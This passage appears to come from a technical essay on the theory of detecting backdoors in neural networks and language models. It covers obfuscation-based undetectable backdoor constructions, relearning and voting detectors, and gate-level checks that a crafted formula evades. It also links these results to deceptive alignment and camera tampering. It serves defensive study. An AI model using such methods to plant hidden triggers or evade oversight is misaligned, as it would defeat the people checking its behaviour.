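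In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) get around this by assuming that honest firms also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The distinguisher must then compare an obfuscated clean model with an obfuscated backdoored one.

In their construction, the firm converts the trained network into a circuit C that reads only the high-order bits of the input. It chooses a random secret seed s*, applies a pseudorandom generator that doubles its length, and stores the result y in a backdoored version of C. The backdoored circuit checks whether the low-order bits of the input contain a seed that the generator maps to y, along with a valid signature of the high-order bits. If so, it outputs whatever the attacker wants, and otherwise it outputs the same as C. The firm then applies iO to the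 backdoored circuit and converts the result back into a network.

The proof that the backdoor is hidden has two steps. The first replaces y with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient algorithm can detect this change, because the generator's output looks random. With a λ-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so a random y is outside its range except with probability at most 2^(−λ). When y is outside the range, no input can activate the backdoor, so the circuit is equivalent to C. The second step uses iO, which makes the obfuscations of the two circuits indistinguishable once C is padded to the same size. The first step relies instead on the pseudorandom generator, and therefore on one-way functions.

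Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that their backdoor is non-replicable, but that property concerns making new triggers, not recognising them. A detector built with knowledge of the design can recognise a trigger without reading the obfuscated code, by changing the low-order bits of the input and running the model again. On a normal input, the output stays the same because C ignores those bits. On a trigger, the change almost certainly breaks the seed or the signature, so the model goes back to its normal answer, and the output changes if the attacker's answer was different.

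This test works against the construction as described. Kalavasis and colleagues say they can modify their attacks to resist proposed defences, so a variant might defeat the test. Their undetectability theorem doesn't settle whether one could.

### Prime numbers and Fermat's test

If static undetectability doesn't rule out runtime detection, one might look directly for a function whose mechanisms are impossible to tell apart. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano asked for a function f where two clearly distinct mechanisms can lead to f(x) = 1 and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which one is responsible for a given x. He had no example at the time, though cryptography can supply a candidate.

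Fermat's test for prime numbers picks a random a below the number n being tested, and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves remainder a. The test is fast even for very large n, because repeated squaring computes the power in few steps. Every prime passes, and most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but Carmichael numbers are composite and pass for every a.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. So we can check each prime factor of 561 separately:

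- For p = 3, p − 1 = 2, and 560 = 2 × 280.
- For p = 11, p − 1 = 10, and 560 = 10 × 56.
- For p = 17, p − 1 = 16, and 560 = 16 × 35.

In each case a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of a^(p−1), so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If p divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0.) Since a⁵⁶¹ and a agree modulo 3, 11 and 17, they also agree modulo 561, so 561 passes.

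A number n without repeated prime factors passes the test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. (ARC omits the requirement about repeated factors, but it is needed, because 4 satisfies the divisibility condition and fails the test for a = 2.) Both 563 and 561 pass, but for very different reasons. The condition holds trivially for 563, which is prime, because its only prime factor is itself. It holds for 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

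This is an instance of the fixed-model variant. M is Fermat's test, the trusted data are random numbers that pass, almost all of which are prime, and 561 is the anomalous input. ARC worries about using such a test to search for inputs. Suppose we want a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a. No prime qualifies, so the search can only return Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a search for plans after which the diamond still appears on camera might return plans that tamper with the cameras, if few plans that actually protect the diamond meet the other requirements.

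The example falls short of what Christiano asked for because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test also checks square roots of 1. When n is an odd prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 on division by n only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or −1. For n = 561 and a = 2, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the test shows that 561 is not prime.

ARC hoped that sufficiently distinct mechanisms are always efficiently distinguishable. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, especially since nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to make the search for counterexamples easy.

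### Existing and being findable

Joe Benton has pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" can mean two things. It can mean that, for a model M, there is an efficient algorithm that determines which mechanism M uses on a given input. Or it can mean that there is an efficient procedure that takes M and produces such an algorithm. Someone who has just trained a model and wants to monitor it needs the procedure, because knowing that a good algorithm exists doesn't tell them what it is.

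A discriminator exists for Fermat's test, because Rabin–Miller separates primes from Carmichael numbers. But nobody knows a general procedure for deriving Rabin–Miller from Fermat's test, and ARC notes that there is no obvious way to do this automatically, even though the two tests are similar in structure. People knew Fermat's test long before they found robust tests in the 1970s, so an automatic method would have to reproduce a mathematical advance.

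Christiano doubts that a procedure could work for every M, since M might be an obfuscated circuit. He prefers a weaker goal, in which the procedure is also given a hint that is no harder to learn than M was. He reasons that if a training process can find an obfuscated circuit, it should be able to find, about as easily, the information needed to undo the obfuscation.

### Storing the trigger

For a model with a single trigger x*, an efficient discriminator always exists. It stores x*, compares each new input with it, and flags a match. It takes about n steps, never runs the model, and never makes a mistake. Finding x* by studying the model may be infeasible, but no theorem can rule out that this discriminator exists.

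Kalavasis and colleagues faced the same problem in choosing their construction. Suppose the firm put a fixed logical formula into the model, and any solution to it activated the backdoor. Solving formulas is hard in general, but for this one formula there is a trivial algorithm with a solution written into it. They therefore use a random seed, which no algorithm chosen in advance can contain except by luck. The runtime detection game has the same protection because the defender's strategy is chosen before the trigger. Under the uniform distribution, a stored guess is therefore right with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

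When the model is fixed in advance, anomalous inputs can be protected from detection only if there are many possible triggers. If the anomalous input is equally likely to be any of 2^(n/2) triggers, a detector that can store n^c of them catches it with probability at most n^c/2^(n/2), which is negligible. Kaneko (2026) makes a practical version of this point in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A defender can block a trigger that is one fixed word, but if the trigger is a general pattern, the attacker can produce a new example for every one the defender blocks.

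Having many triggers isn't enough, though, because a short rule may cover all of them. The signature backdoor has an enormous number of triggers, but the checking routine recognises every one.

Kaneko proves a similar result for backdoors that an attacker installs only by choosing labels for training examples. If the attack works, the trained model is itself a discriminator, because one can run it on an input and see whether the backdoor fires. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a discriminator with the same guarantee. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

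The theorem assumes that the defender can get representative labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard in practice. It also doesn't apply to attackers who write the backdoor into the weights or into the random numbers used in training, or who choose the function directly, as in Christiano and colleagues' game.

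## Detectors that provably work

When an attacker writes a backdoor directly into a function, as in the runtime detection game, the defender has no poisoned training run to repeat, but it can use the function to label as many random inputs as it likes. Christiano and colleagues' detector trains a fresh model on these labels, runs it on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if its output differs from the function's. The trigger is unlikely to appear among the random samples, so the fresh model should learn the reference function rather than the backdoor.

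How well this works depends on how many samples learning takes, and the standard measure of that is the VC dimension.

### VC dimension

A class of functions F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in F gives exactly those outputs. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of F is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

For example, the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because some of its functions output 1 there and others output 0, but it shatters no pair, because none of its functions outputs 1 on both inputs. The class of all functions on three bits shatters the whole set of eight inputs, so its VC dimension is 8.

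A class with VC dimension d must contain at least 2^d functions, so if R bits are enough to describe any function in the class, d is at most R. Polynomial-size circuits therefore have polynomial VC dimension. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's companion post to the paper.

### How often the defender must lose

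Christiano and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 says that the best confidence with which a defender can win the game is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

Here ε is the largest fraction of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the original, and Θ hides a constant factor. The proof shows that some attacker makes every defender fail with probability at least the smaller of ½ and ½(d − 1)ε, where d is the VC dimension. It also shows that some defender fails with probability at most 15dε. The theorem puts no limit on the defender's running time.

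The class of all functions on three bits shows why some failures are unavoidable. Suppose the attacker writes every function as a truth table, picks f at random from the 256 possibilities, and flips its output at the trigger x*. The result f* is also a uniformly random function, whatever x* is. A defender who receives the table for C2 and the input 101 can't tell whether the attacker flipped C0 at 101, or whether C2 was the original function and 101 came up by chance. If ε is at least 1/8, the defender can only guess.

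For smaller ε, the attacker uses a shattered set of d inputs. It gives probability ε to each of d − 1 of them and the remaining probability to the last one, which it never tampers with. The defender has to guess whenever the drawn input is one of the first d − 1, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε.

### Relearning and voting

The detector relies on a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. For any class of VC dimension d and any distribution, it takes m − 1 random labelled inputs and predicts the label of one more random input, with error probability at most d/m. The detector works like this:

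1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with the function it received.
2. Use them to predict the output on the input it received.
3. Repeat r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), so each vote uses 200,000 samples and the prediction error is at most about 0.5%.

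If the defender received the original function and a random input, it fails only when more than half the votes are wrong. On average, at most 0.5% of the votes are wrong, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failure is at most 1%. Extra votes don't necessarily reduce this probability, because all the votes concern the same input, and some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample.

If the defender received the backdoored function and the trigger, a vote can also go wrong if its sample includes an input on which f* and f disagree. The probability of this is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 20%, per vote. These errors are independent between votes, so the probability that they affect a quarter or more of r votes is at most exp(−r/200), which is less than one in 20,000 for 2,000 votes. The probability that ordinary prediction errors affect a quarter or more of the votes is at most 2%.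 The detector can fail only if one of these two kinds of error affects at least a quarter of the votes.

Averaging the two cases gives a failure probability of about 1.5%, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. The unavoidable failure probability for these values is about 0.05%, so the theorem leaves a 30-fold gap.

Larger samples wouldn't necessarily work better. With 5 million inputs per vote, the bound on the prediction error falls to 0.02%, but almost every sample could then contain an input where f* and f disagree, and the fresh model might learn the backdoor from it. Voting lets the detector keep each sample small, an idea that Christiano and colleagues adapted from work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

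### Why this takes exponential time

The 1994 prediction method builds a graph whose vertices are the labellings of the m inputs (the samples and the new one) that functions in F can produce. An edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. The known labels leave at most two candidates, which differ only on the new input, so predicting means picking one end of an edge. The method picks an end for every edge in advance, so that for each labelling, at most d of its edges have the other end picked. Since the new input is equally likely to be any of the m, the error probability is at most d/m.

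This graph can be enormous. For d = 1,000 and m = 200,001, some classes produce more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ labellings.

An efficient detector needs an efficient learner, which is usually defined using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class F is efficiently PAC learnable if some algorithm meets these conditions for every function f in F and every distribution over inputs. The algorithm receives random inputs labelled by f, an error parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a quickly computable hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

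A simple example is the class of functions that compute the AND of some subset of the n input bits. The learner starts with the AND of all n bits and drops any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2). The proof uses the same voting scheme, but with the PAC learner. For a failure probability of at most 1%, it sets both of the learner's parameters to a twelfth of 1% and uses 922 votes. If the learner needs a million examples at those settings, ε must be at most one in five million, so that at least 80% of the samples contain no input where f* and f disagree. The definition of "efficiently defendable" allows this because it requires the detector to succeed only when the backdoor is rare enough.

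### Other ways to recover the original answer

The fresh model acts as a kind of regularisation because it is close to the given function but less likely to contain a strange exception. Christiano and colleagues analyse another way to get such a model, in which the detector draws a random function h from F, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with h's distance from the given function. The detector then accepts the input if h and the given function agree on it. Since f and f* are so close, they lead to nearly the same distribution over h, even though the attacker designed f* with the trigger in mind.

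If the starting weights are chosen suitably, this detector is as good as relearning up to a logarithmic factor and needs only one draw. Christiano and colleagues hope that practical versions could use small random changes to a network's parameters instead of training new networks from scratch.

If the reference function is highly structured, recovering its value at one input can take far less work than relearning the function. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, describe a method for polynomials over a finite field. Suppose the reference function is a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, and the model is wrong on at most one input in twelve. To find the correct value at x*, the method picks a random line through x*, runs the model at four other points on the line, fits a cubic in one variable to the answers, and evaluates it at x*. Each of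 the four points is uniformly random on its own, so all four answers are correct with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable. Relearning the whole polynomial would require finding up to 176,851 coefficients.

This works even if the attacker chooses x*. The symmetry that makes attacker-chosen triggers damaging in general doesn't apply here, because two different low-degree polynomials can't agree on nearly all inputs. Therefore, only one polynomial is close enough to the model to be the reference function.

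### Limits of relearning

The bounds are weak for large models. If a network's VC dimension were 7 billion, the guarantee of 15dε would beat guessing only if the backdoor affected fewer than about one input in 200 billion. But learning usually does better in practice than VC theory predicts, and *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a detector based on learning would benefit from this too.

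A more serious worry in the same post is that relearning may depend on the game's trigger being random. Sampling avoids a random trigger, but if ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training another one could easily reproduce the deception.

Relearning also can't detect a mechanistic anomaly that leaves the output unchanged. A fresh model that has perfectly learned C1 also outputs 1 on 110, so the detector accepts 110 even if only 111 counts as normal. In the vault example, a relearned predictor could forecast the same reassuring footage after the theft.

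### Defence without learning

The converse of Corollary 5.2 is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function: a detector can work even when the class of functions can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which reads its outputs from a different part of the random function. No efficient algorithm can PAC learn this class. But any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, which is too many for one to be a valid backdoored version of the other. The attacker therefore has no valid backdoor to choose, and a detector that accepts every input wins.

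They then make the example less trivial by letting each function have one exception, an input whose output the function's description specifies separately. Now the attacker can plant a backdoor, and the class is still not efficiently learnable. The detector reads the description and checks whether the given input is the exception. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the shared random function, but have not proved it.

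### Deep leaves in decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class where inspecting the function works better than relearning it. Each internal node tests one input bit and sends the input left or right, and each leaf holds an output. A tree's size is its number of leaves, and a leaf's depth is the number of different bits tested on the path to it.

Theorem 6.1 concerns trees of polynomial size when inputs are uniformly random. The detector follows the given input down the tree and rejects it if the leaf it reaches is too deep. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no random samples.

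For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, a detector can reject every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the false alarm rate is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

To see why the trigger must reach a deep leaf of f*, suppose it reaches depth a in the original tree f and depth b in f*. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input as they do on the trigger. There are at most a + b bits to match, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs. That fraction can't exceed ε, so b must be at least log₂(1/ε) − a.

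The trigger is random and the attacker chose f before seeing it, so a is at most 19 except with probability about 0.1%. If ε is at most 2⁻³⁹, roughly one in 550 billion, then a + b is at least 39, so b is at least 20 whenever a is at most 19. The detector therefore catches the trigger except with probability about 0.1%.

C2 is a small example of this. A tree for C0 tests x1 and then, if necessary, x2. A tree for C2 must also test x3 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so 101 moves from a leaf at depth 2 to one at depth 3. The harmless input 100 moves too, so the rule is reliable only for larger trees and rarer triggers.

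Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. A learner that can choose its own inputs can learn these trees efficiently, and a defender who holds the tree can choose inputs. So relearning works for trees too, but it generally requires at least as many evaluations as there are input bits, while the depth check needs one.

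Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it is based on how f* computes its output on the given input. The depth check also flags an input that takes a rare path to the usual answer, which relearning would miss. But the proof depends heavily on the uniform distribution. If the first 20 bits of every normal input were 1, normal inputs could easily reach depth 20.

### A backdoor that looks normal at every gate

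Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats the obvious extension of the depth check to formulas, which are circuits in which each gate feeds at most one other gate. For each gate, the extended check tests whether the pair of bits the gate receives on the given input would be unusual on a random input.

With 100 input bits, the reference function is x99 AND x100. Read's backdoored formula keeps a running value v, which starts as x1. For each k from 2 to 99, it updates v to

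(v OR (x100 AND xk)) AND xk

and the last v is the output.

If x100 = 1, each update sets v to xk, so the output is x99, which matches the reference function. If x100 = 0, each update sets v to v AND xk, so the output is 1 only if x1 to x99 are all 1. The formula therefore differs from the reference function on only one input, ninety-nine 1s followed by a 0.

On that input, every update looks ordinary:

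| Gate | Bits received on the trigger | Frequency on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x100 AND xk | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| v OR the result | 1, 0 | at least 1/8 |
| that result AND xk | 1, 1 | at least 1/4 |

Every gate receives each of its four possible input patterns with probability at least 1/8. This is because half of the inputs have x100 = 1, and on those inputs v is a copy of the latest bit, so it takes both values equally often.

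The formula is functionally equivalent to (x1 AND x2 AND ... AND x99) OR (x99 AND x100). In this version, the long AND outputs 1 on the trigger. It does so on a random input with probability only 2⁻⁹⁹, so the check raises an alarm. A gate-by-gate check can therefore give opposite results on equivalent formulas.

In Read's version, the trigger can be detected from a combination of bits that no single gate receives. By the 50th bit, v = 1 and x100 = 0 occur together on fewer than one random input in 10¹⁵. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) Checking that pair of wires would catch this backdoor, but checking pairs might not catch others. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it, which would require a way to find a version that reveals the trigger.

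Relearning detects the trigger in this example because it does not depend on how the formula is written. Among 100 random examples labelled by Read's formula, about 25 have label 1, and the simple AND learner almost certainly keeps only x99 and x100. The learned function then outputs 0 on the trigger, while Read's formula outputs 1. But this relies on knowing that the reference function is a plain AND, and the class of all polynomial-size formulas is much harder to learn.

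### The question of shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about computational hardness. If it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large secret primes, this class is not efficiently PAC learnable, so Corollary 5.2 doesn't apply. Their impossibility theorem for general circuits doesn't settle the question either, since the obfuscated circuits it uses might be too deep to belong to the class.

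Christiano and colleagues call finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable a central challenge for follow-up work. The problem still appears to be open. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, lists decision trees and classes with small VC dimension as those shown to be defendable in the game, and reports no answer for shallow circuits.

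ARC has since made progress on mechanistic algorithms for other problems. *Where did D go?*, a critique of the gap between ARC's motivation and its results, credits ARC with a method for intersections of random half-spaces that is competitive with sampling, and with partial progress on two-layer neural networks.

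## Why indistinguishability obfuscation alone does not defeat detection

Unlike checking the leaves of a decision tree or the gates of a formula, relearning is a black-box detector. It uses the suspect program only by running it, so it works just as well when the program is obfuscated.

### Detectors that only run the program

Any black-box detector with fixed coin tosses reaches the same verdict whether it runs with C or iO(C). Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so the detector's first query gets the same answer in both cases, its second query is therefore the same, and so on. This holds however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the code, and it requires no hardness assumption. The detector may take longer with iO(C), because each run of iO(C) can be polynomially slower than a run of C.

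For example, suppose a program has 40 input bits and its reference function is x1 AND x3 AND x7. An attacker draws a random trigger x*, flips the output on x*, and obfuscates the result. Suppose also that a reader can learn nothing useful from the obfuscated code, which is more than iO guarantees.

The defender receives the program and x*. It runs the program on 1,000 random inputs and gives the answers to the simple AND learner, which drops any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1.

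- About 125 of the examples have label 1, because x1, x3 and x7 are all 1 on one input in eight. The learner never drops these three bits.
- Each of the other 37 bits is 0 in about half of those 125 examples. The probability that the learner fails to drop all 37 is less than 10⁻²⁶.
- There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, so the probability that x* is among the 1,000 samples is less than 10⁻⁹.

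So with probability about 1 − 10⁻⁹, the learner returns exactly x1 AND x3 AND x7. This formula disagrees with the program only on x*, so the defender raises an alarm on x* and there are no false alarms.

Unlike a runtime detector, a static detector does not have x*. It could learn the reference function from the same 1,000 runs, but not whether the program departs from it anywhere. This gap widens as inputs get longer. With 400 input bits, 1,000 examples are still enough to learn the formula, but the probability of sampling the trigger falls below 10⁻¹¹⁷.

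The defender doesn't have to recover the formula exactly. If the reference function were an AND of 30 bits, every example would almost certainly have label 0, and the learner would keep all 40 bits. Its formula would be wrong on about one input in a billion, and a random trigger is very unlikely to be one of those inputs.

The flipped function f* is not an AND of input bits. Christiano and colleagues require f* to come from the same class as f, but their proof that learnable classes are defendable does not use that requirement. The learner only has to work for the reference function f, because most of its samples contain no input where f* and f differ. The attacker can therefore choose any circuit for f*, obfuscated or not, as long as it differs from f on few enough inputs.

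Obfuscation disables some white-box detectors. An obfuscated decision tree is a circuit with no visible leaves, so the depth check cannot be applied to it directly. But a detector can still relearn the tree by running the circuit on chosen inputs.

To escape relearning, the attacker needs a reference function that no efficient learner can predict. The definition of iO doesn't provide one.

### If P equals NP

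P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. For example, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is in NP, because one can check a proposed input by running the circuit. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP.

If P = NP, then iO exists and polynomial-size circuits are efficiently defendable. This follows from published results in three steps, though Christiano and colleagues don't make the argument.

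Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm can replace any circuit C with the first of the smallest circuits equivalent to it, in some fixed order. Whether two circuits differ on some input is an NP question, so if P = NP, it can be answered efficiently. The algorithm can then efficiently check whether a proposed completion of a partly written circuit is equivalent to C, so whether such a completion exists is also an NP question. The obfuscator can therefore write its output one symbol at a time, checking at each step that a completion still exists. It gives the same output for all equivalent circuits, which makes it a perfect iO.

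This obfuscator turns C0 and C1 into the single gate x1 AND x2. It turns C2 into a two-gate circuit for x1 AND (x2 OR x3), in which neither gate singles out the trigger 101.

Circuits of bounded size can be learned from labelled examples. The learner looks for any circuit of the permitted size that fits all the examples. If each circuit takes R bits to describe, there are at most 2ᴿ of them. A circuit that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the probability that any such circuit fits them all is at most 2ᴿ(1 − ε)ᵐ. For R = 10,000, ε = 1% and m = 700,000, this bound is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

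Polynomially many examples are therefore enough whether or not P = NP. The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits them, which takes exponential time with the general method. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, P = NP would make this search efficient, because checking whether a proposed circuit fits the examples is easy.

**Learnable classes are defendable.** This is Christiano and colleagues' Corollary 5.2, so relearning catches the trigger.

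A proof that the existence of iO alone makes polynomial-size circuits undefendable would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Such a proof may exist, but it is unlikely to follow from the definition of iO in a few lines.

The argument also works with randomised algorithms. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient randomised algorithm solves with a small probability of error. RP is the same except that the algorithm can only err by answering "no" when the answer is "yes". *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) credits Pitt and Valiant with showing in 1988 that circuits are efficiently learnable if RP = NP. If BPP contains NP, then RP = NP, because a randomised algorithm can build a solution piece by piece and check it before answering "yes". iO also exists if BPP contains NP, so a proof that iO alone defeats detection would also prove that BPP doesn't contain NP.

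None of this makes detection more likely to succeed in practice, where NP problems are probably hard.

### How little has to be added

Adding very little to iO makes detection fail for general circuits. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues (2014) prove in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that one-way functions exist if NP ⊄ io-BPP and there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for polynomial-size circuits.

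The prefix "io" stands for "infinitely often" and has nothing to do with obfuscation. A problem is in io-BPP if some efficient randomised algorithm solves it at infinitely many input lengths, even if it fails at others. The assumption therefore means that for some NP problem, every efficient randomised algorithm fails on at least one input at all but finitely many lengths. This is a worst-case assumption, so one hard input per length is enough, and nobody has to know how to find it. A one-way function requires much more, because it must be hard to invert on random inputs.

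Komargodski and colleagues ultimately wanted to derive one-way functions from iO and P ≠ NP, but their theorem assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The proof is simplest for an obfuscator that always preserves behaviour. Let Z be a circuit that outputs 0 on every input, and let f(r) be the program the obfuscator makes from Z with coin tosses r. The function f is easy to compute. Suppose an efficient algorithm A can invert it. Take any logical formula φ, and pad Z to the same size. Obfuscate φ with random coin tosses to get a program P, then run A on P to search for coin tosses that turn Z into P.

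- If no input satisfies φ, then φ and Z are equivalent. P is then indistinguishable from an obfuscation of Z, so A succeeds about as often as it does on real obfuscations of Z.
- If some input satisfies φ, then P outputs 1 on that input. No obfuscation of Z ever outputs 1, so the coin tosses don't exist and A must fail.

Running A repeatedly therefore shows whether φ is satisfiable. Every NP problem reduces to satisfiability, so if NP is hard in the required sense, A can't exist and f is one-way.

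The full theorem also covers obfuscators that change a program's behaviour with negligible probability. With such an obfuscator, a rare failure could turn Z into P even when φ is satisfiable, so the existence of suitable coin tosses no longer shows whether φ is satisfiable. Komargodski and colleagues instead estimate how many there are. They obfuscate Z twice, then estimate how many coin tosses would give the same result when the obfuscator is run on an obfuscation of φ, and how many would when it is run on a single obfuscation of Z. The first number is far smaller if φ is satisfiable. Otherwise the two are roughly equal, because a larger difference would let the estimate break iO.

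The estimate uses a larger function that returns f's output, a random hash function, and the first k bits of the hash of the coin tosses. An inverter for this function can usually match a random k-bit value when many coin tosses are available, but not when k is much larger than the logarithm of their number. The largest k at which the inverter succeeds therefore gives the approximate number of available coin tosses.

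Goldwasser and Rothblum had already used a similar idea to show that iO's security almost certainly must depend on limits to the distinguisher's computing time. If an efficient obfuscator always preserved behaviour and gave exactly the same distribution of programs for equivalent circuits, every unsatisfiable formula φ would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability. The proof would consist of two sets of coin tosses, one for obfuscating φ and one for obfuscating a known unsatisfiable formula of the same size, that produce the same program. Even if the two distributions were only statistically close, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

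Once one-way functions are available, Christiano and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies. If iO exists, combining these results gives two cases:

| How hard NP is | Do one-way functions exist? | Are polynomial-size circuits efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| NP ⊆ BPP | No | Yes |
| NP ⊄ io-BPP | Yes | No |

If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, whether general circuits are defendable depends only on whether NP is hard in the worst case. The only case this does not cover is one where efficient algorithms solve all NP problems at infinitely many input lengths but not at every length.

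An attacker with a real obfuscator would probably not need Komargodski and colleagues' theorem, because in practice nobody would have iO alone. Ilango and Lombardi point out in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (2025) that all known constructions of iO rely on assumptions that imply NP problems are hard on average. Jain and colleagues' construction, for instance, assumes a pseudorandom generator, and any pseudorandom generator that stretches its input is a one-way function.

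The second row of the table concerns the class of all polynomial-size circuits, though, and relearning x1 AND x3 AND x7 is just as easy even if one-way functions exist. Someone who claims that obfuscation defeats detection for a particular model also needs to show that the model's reference function is hard to learn, or at least that relearning fails for another reason.

### What iO does hide from a detector

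The results so far concern backdoors that change the output. If an anomaly changes only how the model computes its usual output, iO can hide it without any one-way function.

If the trusted data again contain only inputs with x3 = 1, the input 110 is anomalous for C1 but normal for C0. A detector A receives 110 and an obfuscation of either C0 or C1.

If A flagged 110 noticeably more often for C1 than for C0, it could be used to win the iO game. The player would keep 110 in its notes, run A on the obfuscated program, and guess C1 whenever A raised an alarm. So if A is efficient, the difference

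| Pr[A flags 110 on iO(C1)] − Pr[A flags 110 on iO(C0)] |

must be negligible. If A catches the anomaly in 99% of obfuscations of C1, it must also raise a false alarm on about 99% of obfuscations of C0.

The same bound holds for 111, so A's advantage in telling 110 from 111 must be nearly the same for both programs. That advantage can still be large. For example, a detector that flags every input with x3 = 0 separates 110 from 111 perfectly, whichever circuit the program came from. But a detector's output can't depend noticeably on anything about the source circuit except its size and the function it computes.

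This limit doesn't affect the conjunction example, because whether a program agrees with x1 AND x3 AND x7 on x* depends only on the function it computes.

The limit also no longer applies if the detector has a copy of C1 and knows that the program came from it. The detector can then ignore the obfuscated program, run C1 on 110, and see that wire e carries a 1. This takes six gate evaluations and doesn't break iO. Players in the iO game can also read every wire of C0 and C1, but they don't know which one the referee obfuscated.

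Christiano and colleagues see a similar opportunity with trained models. Developers have access to the whole training process, including the data, which may let them detect a trigger even if the final model is obfuscated.

### Whether the mechanism belongs to the source circuit

Whether a detector is wrong to clear 110 on an obfuscation of C1 depends on whether "mechanism" refers to the source circuit or to the program given to the detector.

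ARC's account of the problem favours judging inputs by the obfuscated program rather than the original, because it explains a model's output in terms of its weights and inputs, without reference to its history. The obfuscator that works if P = NP turns the program into the single gate x1 AND x2, which does the same thing on 110 as on 111, so on this account the detector is right not to flag 110.

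Garg and colleagues' 2013 construction for deep circuits is less straightforward. Its obfuscated program contains an encrypted copy of the source circuit and evaluates it without decrypting it. If the source is C1, the value of wire e is present in encrypted form, and someone with the decryption key could read it. The two routes therefore arguably exist in the obfuscated program, but an efficient detector can't distinguish an encrypted C1 from an encrypted C0. So judging mechanisms by the obfuscated program doesn't guarantee that a detector can find them.

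One reason to define anomalies using the source circuit is that somebody designed or trained it, so its wires may correspond to meaningful things, whereas many wires in an obfuscated program exist only because of the obfuscator. But under this definition, rewriting C0 as C1 before obfuscation creates an anomaly without changing what the program computes.

Thomas Read's backdoored formula raises the same difficulty without any obfuscation. A gate-by-gate check misses the trigger on his formula but flags it on an equivalent one. If a defender padded both formulas to the same size and obfuscated them before checking, any efficient check would have to flag the trigger about equally often on both, but it might miss the trigger on both.

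The choice between two equivalent predictors may matter less for the diamond in the vault. Whether a thief took the diamond doesn't depend on which predictor is used, so the owner wants the same verdict for both when they receive the same input. Indistinguishability obfuscation allows a detector that flags the theft on both obfuscated predictors. But the detector can't work by recovering a wire that tracks the theft in one source circuit if an equivalent circuit of the same size reveals nothing about that wire.

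## Differing-inputs and virtual black-box obfuscation

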